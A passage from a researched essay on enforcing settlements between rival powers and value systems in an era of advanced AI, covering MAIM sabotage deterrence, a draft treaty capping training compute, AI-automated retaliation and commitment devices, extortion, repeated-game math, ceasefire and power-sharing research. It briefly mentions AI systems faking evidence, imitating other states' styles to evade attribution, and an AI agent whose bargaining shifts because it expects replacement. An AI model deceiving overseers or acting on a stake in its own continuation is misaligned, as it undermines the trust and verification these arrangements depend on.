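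Advanced AI could also give rival powers more penalties short of war. Powers that trade little with each other have few such penalties. If both economies ran on data centers, each power could cut off some of the other's computing without killing anyone. A state with an overdue payment of 100 units, for example, might lose computing worth 200 units until it paid. The penalty would be much harsher if hospitals and food supplies depended on the same machines, or if the settlement also protected AI systems running on them.

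Neither part helps a religious minority inside one of the powers, which has no data centers to switch off and would still need another state to act for it.

### Giving several states the power to enforce

MAIM leaves each power to act alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, and enforce the ban together. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others.

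The draft treaty sets numerical limits in place of the unclear line around automated research. It would ban any training run of more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for any run above a hundredth of that limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means.

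These limits become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, an AI that now requires a training run at the banned limit could be trained below the monitoring limit in a little over four years, so the treaty also restricts research on better algorithms. It lets countries keep their existing chips so that people can keep using current AI, though this shortens the warning time if a country breaks the agreement. If countries destroyed their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

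This kind of enforcement seems strongest against smaller countries. The United States and China together could probably stop almost anyone else, but the council would have trouble acting against one of its two founding members. The treaty would rely on those two countries' fear of each other, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. Scher and colleagues accept this to some extent, since they want both countries to be able to check compliance independently.

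A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would give more states the means to act. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few monitored sites far from cities, and would cut off a violator's access in stages. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off the chips remotely, and any member state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites as a last resort. The low voting threshold would prevent a coalition from protecting a dangerous project by blocking action, as Russia protected Syria by vetoing UN Security Council action over chemical weapons.

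A low threshold also makes the switch easier to abuse. In a group of 20 states where any six could turn off the chips, six governments that shared a religion or an ideology could coerce the others by threatening their economies. Requiring 12 votes would stop a group of six from doing this, but nine states could then block action against a friend. The missiles are meant for cases where a vote is blocked, but they would work only while the strongest power could not shoot them down.

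### Machines bound to a threat or a promise

Leaders may hesitate to retaliate when they have nothing left to gain by it. Forethought suggests that each side could hand the decision to AI systems programmed to retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union built a crude system of this kind, known as Dead Hand, so that it could launch its missiles even if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. An AI system could also respond to small breaches with proportionate penalties.

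In an earlier example, retaliation was only 56% likely, because the forces had a four-in-five chance of surviving an attack and the leaders had a seven-in-ten chance of using them. If an AI system made retaliation certain whenever the forces survived, the chance would rise to 80%. A party that values each unit equally would then be deterred even if retaliation left it with as much as 3,750 of the 10,000 units it had won, instead of 1,000. Automation could thus make a smaller threat sufficient. But it would not help the forces survive, and if their chance of surviving is below one-half, no threat of retaliation will deter such a party if it is otherwise sure of winning.

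Forethought also describes an arrangement in which each side would write the terms of the deal into an AI system that could damage its own country's assets if its government broke the deal. In the same example, a party that expects to win all 10,000 units after a breach would have to lose at least half of them for the breach not to leave it better off. If it thought it had a 30% chance of disabling the system first, the system would have to destroy about 71% of the winnings. At a 50% chance, it would have to destroy all of them.

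A self-punishing device could protect a party that has no forces of its own, such as a religious minority inside a great power. But it has to withstand an owner who built it, houses it and may have decades to find a way around it.

Both devices make a commitment more credible only if the other side can check them. Forethought calls this the familiar problem of observation "one layer removed", because a rival that once had to watch the owner's behavior must now confirm what the owner's device would do. Owners have good reasons to cheat. A fake retaliation system deters as well as a real one while the rival believes in it, and a fake self-punishing device lets its owner sign the deal and then break it without punishment. Inspectors would have to search for hidden switches and repeat the search after every software update. If they learned enough about a retaliation system to trust it, they might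 also learn how to disable it.

The owner may not know exactly what the device will do either. Scher and colleagues note that an AI's behavior emerges from training and is not written line by line by developers, and nobody can say with certainty how the system would act in a situation unlike those it trained on. A war over a broken settlement would probably be such a situation.

Mistakes could also spread from one device to the other. Suppose one device misreads an event and imposes a penalty of 100 units. If each device then treats the other's penalty as a new breach and responds with 80% of what it just lost, they would destroy 500 units in total before the exchange died out. If each responded in full, the exchange would never end. Each device would also enforce its maker's reading of the terms. Catholics and Protestants read the rule about bishops in the Peace of Augsburg differently from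 the start, and machines built to enforce those readings would have been in conflict as soon as a bishop converted.

### Credible extortion

A machine that makes threats to punish breaches of a settlement believable can also be used for extortion over matters unrelated to the settlement. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit herself to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, he would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

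Rival value systems are especially exposed to threats, because what one abhors may mean nothing to the other. A government with no religion could threaten to build over the graves of a community that holds its dead sacred, while regarding the graves as an ordinary building site. Carrying out such a threat could also take far fewer resources than the victim would give up to prevent it. Suppose each unit Alice spends on cruelty is as bad for Bob as losing 40 units of his own. If carrying out her threat would take 50 units, Bob would give up as many as 2,000 to prevent it. But if Alice has no way to commit herself to the threat, he might refuse, since she gains nothing by spending the 50 units after he has said no.

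Even a few threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way was 50 times as bad as a well-spent unit is good on some moral view, then about half the value of the future would be lost on that view. Forethought adds that people with better moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

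Allowing enforcement while forbidding extortion is hard because the two can involve the same act. In 1719 Prussia closed a Catholic church to make the Elector Palatine return a church to the Calvinists. If Prussia had demanded a province instead, the same closure would have been extortion. The difference is whether the threatener demands more than the settlement already gives it. This distinction helps only if the parties agree on what the settlement gives them. Without that agreement, Ferdinand II could present the Edict of Restitution as a demand for what the Peace of Augsburg already gave the Catholics.

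Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice, but doubts that a legal system that reliably banned them would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Parties that expected to gain from extortion would have little reason to agree to a ban. However, if inspectors could see exactly what a commitment device would do, they could confirm that it would enforce the settlement and do nothing else. Checking compliance with a ban on extortion by machine may therefore be about as hard as checking the devices themselves.

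Tobias Baumann's work on surrogate goals, which Forethought cites, offers a different remedy. A party, or an AI system acting for it, takes on an extra aversion to something harmless, such as a certain kind of metal sphere, and responds to threats about the spheres exactly as it would to threats about what it cares about. An extortionist would then have no reason to prefer the harmful threat, and carrying out the harmless one would only produce some spheres. But the extortionist has to believe in the new aversion, which brings back the problem of checking whether a commitment is real. A religious community also cannot easily decide to find spheres as terrible as sacrilege, though an AI negotiator might be able to.

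A party could also use a commitment device to bind itself never to give in to extortion. This might discourage threats if everyone knew about it in time. But if the extortionist had already bound itself to act, neither side could back down, and the machines would carry out the threat.

### How advanced AI could change the conditions

Deterrence depends on detecting a breach, and AI could make that easier or harder. It could search satellite images and intercepted messages far faster than human analysts, but it could also help a government fake convincing evidence that it was far behind. A secret project run mostly by AI might also need so few people that hardly anyone could defect. After signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on them, and Western governments learned the scale of the program only from defectors.

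AI could make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that it could imitate another country's coding and communication styles, which would weaken any threat to punish the culprit. MAIM avoids this problem because the sabotage is itself the deterrent, but a lasting settlement would need to punish the right party.

Researchers disagree most about whether retaliatory forces would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, while Wildeford and Delaney think countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Neither side has much direct evidence, because the weapons in question do not yet exist. Wildeford and Delaney also note that a rival may be able to steal an advanced model, because it is a set of computer files. Theft would narrow the leader's advantage and make a desperate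 attack less likely.

Published work on MAIM relies mostly on comparisons with nuclear weapons, a few cases of sabotage, and role-playing exercises. MIRI asks why, if the reasoning behind MAIM is right, states have not already gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects. Governments may not yet believe that AI could be decisive, or they may fear escalation more than losing the race, and these explanations imply opposite behavior later. According to Forethought, there is even less public work on extortion, partly because researchers worry that writing about such threats could make them more likely.

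## Agreements that repeated dealing can enforce

Two parties that expect to deal with each other for a long time can punish a breach by ending cooperation, which is a milder penalty than sabotage or missiles. If one power stops its yearly transfers of resources, the other can close its markets or stop sharing its medical research, and both lose the gains from future cooperation. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outsider compelling it.

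### The condition for keeping a bargain

Game theorists study such agreements with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties separately choose to comply or cheat. A party that cheats while the other complies receives *T*, the temptation. If both comply, each receives *R*, the reward. If both cheat, each receives *P*, the punishment. A party that complies while the other cheats receives *S*, the sucker's payoff, the lowest of the four. In a single round, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and receive *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

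Now suppose the rounds go on with no known end, and each party complies until the other cheats, then cheats forever after. Let the discount factor *δ* be what one unit received next round is worth today. Complying forever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good when

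*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the cheater's gain in the first round, and the bottom is that gain plus the cheater's loss in each later round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0 in his computer tournaments of the game around 1980. With these payoffs, *δ* has to be at least 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. At 0.5, complying and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 14.

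A party's *δ* may be low because it is impatient or because it thinks the relationship may end. A party that values next year's payoff at 98% of this year's, but sees a 10% chance that the relationship will end before then, has a *δ* of about 0.88. Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

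Ceasefires between states work similarly. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) describes each side as committed to the ceasefire only as long as the other is. This works only if the long-run gains from peace exceed the gains from attacking, each side trusts the other or can detect an attack in time to respond, and both can keep accidents from growing into war.

### How cooperation unravels

The simple condition assumes that the victim sees a breach after one round. If the cheater collects *T* for *k* rounds before the victim notices, *δᵏ* has to meet the threshold. The table shows the effects of slow detection and a bigger temptation, with *R* at 3 and *P* at 1.

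| Cheater's payoff per round until the victim responds | Lowest *δ* if the victim responds after one round | Lowest *δ* if the victim responds after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

A breach that ends the game is worse, because more patient parties then have more reason to break the agreement. Suppose one side can spend this round conquering the other, earning nothing, and then hold both shares, worth 6 a round. Conquest is then worth 6*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*), against 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*) for complying. The threshold for *δ* is again 0.5, but now the parties above it attack, because they care most about the later rounds, when they would hold both shares.

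Repeated dealing can also fail to enforce a treaty when both sides know which round is the last. If a treaty ends for good in year 20, neither side has anything to lose by cheating that year. Since both will cheat then whatever happens, neither gains anything by complying in year 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. But when Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had students play many ten-round games, experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end. With more practice, they began cheating earlier.

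The threat to cheat forever is also hard to believe. After a breach, both sides get 1 a round when they could have 3, so both would rather forgive and start again, and a party that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. Game theorists usually solve this with a punishment that benefits the victim, who then has no reason to cancel it. For one round the cheater complies while the victim does not, so the victim gets 5 and the cheater 0, and then both return to 3. With these payoffs, a party has good reason not to cheat if *δ* is at least two-thirds, and a party that has cheated will accept its punishment if *δ* is at least one-third. Paying compensation works in this way, and so to some extent did the Soviet decision to tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar.

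Shorter punishments also limit the harm from mistakes. If there is a 2% chance each year that one side will misread an innocent act as a breach, an agreement in which any perceived breach ends cooperation permanently lasts 50 years on average. An agreement with a one-round penalty survives the mistake, though it needs more patient parties.

### When others join the punishment

A victim too small to hurt the cheater may need help. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom, and Barry Weingast, studies this problem among medieval merchants. A ruler who welcomed foreign traders could profit from their business or rob them. Once trade had reached its most profitable level, losing one merchant hardly mattered to the ruler, so a single victim's boycott was a weak threat.

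Suppose a ruler can seize 30 units from one trading company, which would then leave, costing him 2 a year. With a *δ* of 0.9, that loss is worth 18 today, so he gains by seizing the 30. If ten companies would leave together, and their trade is worth 100 a year to him, the loss is worth 900 and he does better not to seize it. But a boycott raises the profits of any merchant who breaks it, because he has the market to himself. Greif and his colleagues argue that merchant guilds solved this problem by punishing members who broke boycotts.

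The Hanse, a league of north German trading towns, used exclusion to enforce its embargoes. When German towns stopped sending grain to Norway in 1284, Bremen refused to take part and lost its place among them. The Norwegian king had to give in. In 1358 the Hanse cut off trade with Flanders and threatened any town or merchant that broke the embargo with permanent exclusion. The Flemish conceded two years later. Exclusion also requires someone to tell everyone else who cheated, as judges did at the Champagne fairs.

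In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast applies similar reasoning to a ruler and two groups of subjects. The ruler needs the support of at least one group. If he violates the rights of one and both resist, he fails and loses power. If only the victims resist, he succeeds and they end up worse off than if they had not resisted. He can therefore attack one group and share the gains with the other. Weingast's example is James II of England, who moved against one political party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. When he turned on the Tories too, the parties combined against him in 1688.

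Whether a bystander resists a ruler depends on how likely it thinks it is to be his next victim. Suppose it would lose 5 units now by resisting, but would stop the ruler for good. If it stands aside, there is a 10% chance each year that he will take 30 units from it. At a *δ* of 0.9, those expected losses have a present value of 27 units, so it resists. If the yearly chance is only 1%, their present value is 2.7 units, so it does nothing.

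An isolated victim is thus in the worst position. Its neighbors may lose little trade when it is harmed, and those who dislike its religion may be sure that nobody will treat them the same way. When Louis XIV closed Protestant churches in 1685, French Catholics had no reason to fear for their own. Even fellow Protestants might not help. Most Lutheran princes stayed out when the archbishop of Cologne tried to keep his state in the 1580s, partly because he had become a Calvinist.

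Weingast thinks the groups need clear limits that both recognize, so that each will see an attack on the other as a breach. The Peace of Westphalia set such a limit with its 1624 date, and its mutual guarantee was meant to keep any church from standing alone.

With only two great powers, there may be no third party whose boycott matters. Smaller countries could still matter if they supplied something essential, such as chipmaking equipment, but their influence would shrink as the great powers learned to make it themselves. Within a country, Weingast's mechanism works because a ruler needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but a government that ran its army and administration with obedient AI systems might not need any group's support.

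### What ceasefires show

Ceasefires between states are a fair test of self-enforcing agreements, because the two sides have just fought and usually keep their armies. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines how long peace lasted after wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. Fortna notes that one ceasefire in the Arab-Israeli war of 1948 failed within three months, while the next lasted for years. She also notes that peace has often broken down between India and Pakistan but has held between the two Koreas.

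In Fortna's study, peace lasted longer after stronger ceasefire agreements. The measures that seemed to help were demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeeping, and joint commissions to settle disputes. Enemies who already want peace may sign stronger agreements, so Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were, and the result held.

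As in civil wars, peacekeepers between states tend to go to the harder cases. Outsiders sent observers or peacekeepers to almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that had fought since the Second World War. War was much more likely to resume where they went, but after accounting for the difficulty of these cases, Fortna found that they made peace last longer. Peacekeepers between states are too few and too lightly armed to stop an invasion, but they can make a surprise attack harder to prepare and can judge who fired first. A government can also complain to them about a small violation instead of having to choose between shooting back and looking weak.

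Other researchers put more weight on power. Suzanne Werner found in 1999 that changes in the two sides' relative strength after a war were the most important cause of a new one. Outside enforcement seemed to make another war more likely, though Werner cautioned that outsiders may choose to guarantee the settlements that were already the most fragile.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and penalties can help but doubt that they are enough when one side expects another war to bring better terms. They found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles, since both sides could then see what terms their strength would support. In repeated-game terms, joint commissions and demilitarized zones help the parties detect and respond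 to cheating, while Werner and Yuen ask whether *R* is high enough for each side to want peace at all.

So far the two views are compatible. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) disagree more sharply in *Ensuring Peace*. They extended Fortna's data to ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. The added years may explain part of the difference, because they include the period after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland but nobody fought to keep them out when they marched back in 1936.

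Lo and colleagues also accounted for whether the winner had replaced the loser's government, which is not on Fortna's list of controls. Peace lasted longer when the winner had done so. This effect faded over time if the new rulers were puppets, but not if the winner had set up a democracy. Replacing the loser's government is a poor model for a settlement between rival value systems, because one side's aims prevail and no opponent is left to bargain with.

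The effect of outside pressure also depends on its form. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared ceasefires from the same period, matching similar cases with and without pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Military pressure may work better because it is harder to mistake for a passing interest. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, similarly conclude from the research that a ceasefire is more likely to collapse if either side thinks the outsiders will soon lose interest.

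The Minsk agreements failed to end the fighting between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2014. The texts were vague about basic matters such as the withdrawal of heavy weapons. International monitors recorded violations but had no authority to attribute them to either side, and there were no penalties. When the parties missed deadlines, they carried on without revising the terms. The agreements also did little about the security concerns behind Russia's intervention, so Moscow had little reason to comply, and better monitoring alone would not have changed that.

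Monitoring a large area takes machines as well as people. Charap and colleagues calculate that monitoring the line of more than 3,300 kilometers in Ukraine at the density of past missions would take about 330,000 peacekeepers, over six times as many as the UN had worldwide in 2025. They recommend drones, tethered balloons, satellites and ground sensors, with AI to help interpret the data, and want any interference with the sensors to count as a violation.

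### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that great powers could use repeated dealing to share the gains from advanced AI. Under "iterative growth", they would agree to grow in proportion, roughly preserving their initial balance of resources and power. If one grew too fast or tried to take a larger share of future resources, the other would retaliate. This works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, growth stays balanced enough that no single breach is decisive, and both sides care enough about the future.

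Forethought compares this to the arms control treaties of the Cold War, but those mostly capped numbers of weapons. Here the parties would have to track a changing ratio. Suppose they agree to double their output every two years, and one party secretly doubles its output every year. After a year it is 41% ahead of the agreed pace, which leaves time for talks and penalties. If AI lets it double every month instead, its lead passes 50% in less than three weeks, and after a year its output is about 2,900 times the agreed level. Inspections every few months would be useful in the first case but nearly useless in the second.

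The parties also have to decide what to do when one could grow faster than the other. Suppose both start with 100 units, and over ten years one could grow by 30% a year and the other by 10%. They would end with about 1,379 and 259 units if neither were restricted. Holding the faster one to 10% would leave each with 259 and forgo 1,120 units. Letting it grow and splitting the total equally would give each 819, but the faster side would then have to hand over 560 units that it could keep.

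Repeated dealing suits such transfers better than a threat of war, because the parties can split the transfers into small installments. A power that skips one installment gains little and puts the rest of the exchange at risk. But the weaker side needs something to offer in return, such as land, minerals, access to its markets or its own promise to slow down.

### Agreements in stages

Forethought also suggests making the deal in stages. A first agreement would cover only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and the parties would commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. Governments that don't know how their own values will change, or how far to trust advice from AI, would then be less afraid to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to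 them. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

Shorter agreements can also be easier to reach. Fearon pointed out in a 1998 article that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach, because states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for a long time.

The drawback of staging is that the stronger party can demand terms that match its strength at renewal. Suppose one side's chance of seizing all of Forethought's 10,000-unit prize has risen to 80% by year 20. If it values every unit equally, it will want about 8,000 units, so the weaker side loses roughly 3,000 of the 5,000 it had expected. A stronger party that values the logarithm of its holdings would still prefer an even split to the gamble, but it has no reason to offer one if the weaker side would accept less. Staging therefore removes much of the insurance that made an early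 deal attractive.

The last-round problem also returns as the deadline approaches. Forethought warns that if both sides know their strength in year 20 will determine the next terms, they may start racing for the better position well before then, and the first agreement may collapse.

Overlapping terms could soften this. Every five years the parties might extend the agreement for another five, so that it always had at least 15 years left to run. A party that refused to renew would lose its advantage only slowly, and its rival would have 15 years' notice. Charap and colleagues recommend a related arrangement for ceasefires, with reviews on a fixed schedule and a list of events, such as repeated violations, that would automatically reopen the terms. The list has to be narrow, because if a party can reopen the agreement just by breaking it, it can use a breach to get better terms.

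### Patient parties and fast growth

Many value systems look well suited to long-term bargains. A church may expect to last for centuries, and a movement that cares about all future people equally has little reason to give later generations less weight. But the people or AI systems that act for a party may have shorter horizons than the party itself. A 70-year-old president may face a last round of bargaining even if the country does not. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it next year is in a similar position, unless it cares about what its successor will receive.

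How much patience helps depends on the chance that one breach will be decisive. In the earlier game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, suppose a cheater gets 5 in the first round, and after that either holds everything, worth 6 a round, or suffers the usual punishment of 1 a round. The table shows the highest chance of a decisive breach at which complying is still at least as good as cheating.

| Discount factor *δ* | Highest chance of a decisive breach |
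|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 40% |

Patience makes the agreement much sturdier at first, but once the chance exceeds 40%, no amount of patience is enough and the agreement needs another penalty, such as retaliation by force. Fear of the other side also weakens the agreement. A party that sees a 10% chance each year that its rival will break away and win has a *δ* of at most 0.9, even if it cares about the distant future as much as the present.

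Rapid growth could therefore undo an agreement even between very patient parties, because it gives the victim of a breach less time to respond and makes a single breach more likely to be decisive. Forethought observes that this likelihood also depends on whether the new technologies favor attack or defense, which nobody can yet know.

Patient parties lose little by growing slowly. If a party discounts the future by 1% a year, delaying all its gains by ten years reduces their value by about 10%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the reduction is about 1%. Two patient powers could therefore agree to slow down until inspections were frequent enough to catch a breach in time. This would work only if no third power was growing faster outside the agreement.

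## Shared institutions in place of an outside guarantor

Repeated dealing may not protect a weaker party that has too little to withhold if the other side breaks the agreement. Such a party can instead ask for what political scientists call power-sharing. Each former enemy gets a fixed share of offices, forces, territory or vetoes, so that it can block or resist a breach.

*Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie, 2014) sorts these terms into four kinds. Political terms divide government posts, as in Bosnia, where Muslims, Serbs and Croats each elect one member of a three-person presidency. Territorial terms let a group govern its own region. Military terms usually merge the two armies, though the 1995 settlement let the Bosnian Serbs keep theirs. Economic terms divide money or resources, as in a 2014 agreement in the Philippines that gave a new Muslim region part of the income from its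 minerals and other natural wealth.

If a president ignores a veto, the other side depends on officials and soldiers to obey the constitution and refuse his orders. A region with its own taxes and police can resist without their help, but it can also rebel more easily.

### What a promised share is worth

Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models a government and a rival group. Control of the state is worth 1. The government either excludes the group or offers it a fixed share *x*, and the group then accepts or fights. If it fights, it wins everything with probability *p*, but fighting reduces its payoff by *c* whether or not it wins. The government might take the share back later, so the group values it at only *Ωx*, where *Ω* runs from 0 for a worthless promise to 1 for a completely reliable one. The group accepts the offer if *Ωx* is at least *p* − *c*.

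Suppose the group has a 40% chance of winning and a war would cost it 0.2. Fighting is worth 0.2 to the group, so a promised 30% share is enough if *Ω* is at least two-thirds. If *Ω* is only one-half, the group needs a promised 40% share. A group with a 15% chance of winning would be worse off fighting, so the government can exclude it and offer nothing. Small religious minorities are often in that position.

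If disarming lowers the group's chance of winning from 40% to 25%, fighting is worth only 0.05 to it, and the government could cut the group's share from 30% to 5% without provoking a war. The group should therefore judge a settlement by what it could still defend after carrying out the terms.

### Permanent and temporary shares

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the agreement covered more of the four kinds of power-sharing. Their 2007 book, *Crafting Peace*, extended the study to 1999 and found the strongest effect when an agreement covered all four. Hoddie suggests that having several terms protects a party if one of them fails. Leaders who accept many terms also show that they want peace, because hardliners on their own side may accuse them of selling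 out.

The insurance is useful because parties often fail to carry out what they sign. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. The parties fully carried out the military terms in only half of them, and peace was more likely to last where they did. Hoddie and Hartzell think keeping a difficult promise convinces the other side that a party wants peace. But parties that already wanted peace may have found the promise easier to keep, and 16 cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

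Power-sharing that ends with an election can also lead the weaker side back to war. Johnson (2020), in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, argues that a government keeps its army after a settlement and usually wins the election that follows, so rebels who expect to lose have a reason to fight again while they still have soldiers. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi returned to war after the first round of the 1992 presidential election went against him. The 2003 settlement in the Democratic Republic of Congo gave armed groups a share of the government only until the 2006 elections. One of them, the RCD, won less than 5% of the vote, and its leaders turned to a new rebellion. Burundi instead gave its Tutsi minority extra seats and required a two-thirds majority for major laws, and both rules continued after the elections.

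Johnson tested the argument on 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed 124 settlements between 1975 and 2015. A settlement counted as successful if the pair stopped fighting within six months and stayed at peace for at least five years, which about 43% did. The table gives model predictions for an average conflict. Each comparison comes from a separate model, so percentages are comparable only within a comparison.

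| Comparison | Terms of the settlement | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the government | No power-sharing | 58% |
| | A coalition until elections | 22% |
| | Permanent constitutional guarantees | 94% |
| Sharing the army | Rebel soldiers join the ranks | 29% |
| | Rebel leaders also share command | 82% |
| National and regional terms | Permanent share of the government or army command | 53% |
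| | Regional autonomy | 67% |
| | Both | 92% |

Only about 22 of the settlements had permanent constitutional guarantees, so the 94% rests on few cases. Johnson found no clear pattern in the conditions that might explain why some parties agreed to share power, but the parties may still differ in unmeasured ways. Violence has also returned to Lebanon, Mali and Mozambique, which had once seemed settled. Promises of peacekeepers made no consistent difference in Johnson's models, whereas Walter's later work found that enemies usually needed both an outsider and specific terms.

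### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers find that only one kind of power-sharing helps, but they disagree about which. Yılmaz (2007), in *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence*, looked at 144 civil wars that ended after 1945, of which 77 had restarted by the end of 2004. Decentralization was the only political institution that lowered the risk of a new war, while veto rights raised it. One possible reason is that vetoes cause deadlock in the capital, while decentralization lets regions keep governing themselves despite it. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found that neither cabinet seats nor regional autonomy helped. Only institutions that protect ordinary people from the government, such as civil liberties and independent courts, made civil war less likely.

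The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, Sambanis (2020) notes that one study counted nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, while another counted 53. In *Territorial arrangements and ethnic conflict management*, Neudorfer, Theuerkauf and Wolff (2025) ran the same analysis with many measures of regional power. Of the 14 measures of regional self-rule, five were clearly associated with a lower risk of ethnic civil war, three were weakly associated with it, and six showed no reliable effect. For example, regions that could borrow money had a lower risk, but control of schools made no clear difference. None of the 14 reliably raised the risk, which is some evidence against the fear that autonomy usually leads to rebellion.

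Governments also share power most readily with groups they fear, so power-sharing, like peacekeeping, goes to the harder cases. When Wucherpfennig accounted for this choice in the statistical model, power-sharing reduced civil conflict. Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022), in *Conclusions for Theory and Policy*, reach the same conclusion about both national and regional power-sharing, and suggest that it may work best before violence first breaks out. These findings concern the power that groups hold in practice. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, found that written rules affect conflict mostly by changing who actually shares power.

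Critics think power-sharing rules matter less than the balance of power behind them. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, found that how a war ended largely determined whether a country adopted such rules, and that the rules did not stop wars from restarting. An essay in The American Prospect (2012) similarly argues that federalism and proportional voting do little by themselves to prevent war.

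Fixed shares can also harden the divisions they are meant to manage. Bosnia reserved its highest offices for Muslims, Serbs and Croats, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled this discriminatory in 2009. Juon (2020), in *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, found that quotas and vetoes for named groups made those groups less likely to rebel but provoked a backlash from others. Evidence that such rules became destabilizing over time was limited, and *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* (2026) argues that scholars have exaggerated their drawbacks. The worst backlash came in Rwanda, where Hutu extremists who opposed sharing power with the Tutsi minority carried out the genocide of 1994.

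### The Swiss cantons

The Swiss Confederation, an alliance of thirteen small states called cantons, had to manage a religious division with almost no central government. The emperor had little real authority over it after 1499. In the 1520s Zürich, Bern, Basel and Schaffhausen adopted the Reformed faith, the Swiss form of Protestantism. Seven cantons stayed Catholic, and Glarus and Appenzell were divided. The Reformed cantons had more people and money, but the Catholic cantons had more votes in the common assembly.

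The two sides could not easily separate, because they owned land together. Seven cantons ruled Thurgau, in the northeast, and took turns appointing its governor for two-year terms, so Zürich's turn came only once in fourteen years. Five of the seven were Catholic. In most other business a canton could refuse to carry out a decision it disliked, but in the shared territories the majority decided.

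The cantons fought over these territories and their faiths three times. In 1531 Zürich and Bern cut off food supplies to the Catholic cantons, which attacked and won at Kappel. The peace let each canton keep its own religion but favored Catholics in the shared lands, where Reformed parishes could return to Catholicism but Catholic parishes could not convert. In 1656 Zürich and Bern went to war after the Catholic canton of Schwyz persecuted its Protestants, and they lost again at Villmergen. They won in 1712, in a war that began over the abbot of St. Gallen's treatment of his subjects in the Toggenburg valley.

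The Peace of Aarau in 1712 gave Catholics and Protestants equal standing in the shared territories. Commissions with equal numbers from each side handled religious disputes there, so the Catholic cantons could no longer decide them by majority vote. Bern gained a share in governing Thurgau, and the Catholic cantons lost their share of some other lands.

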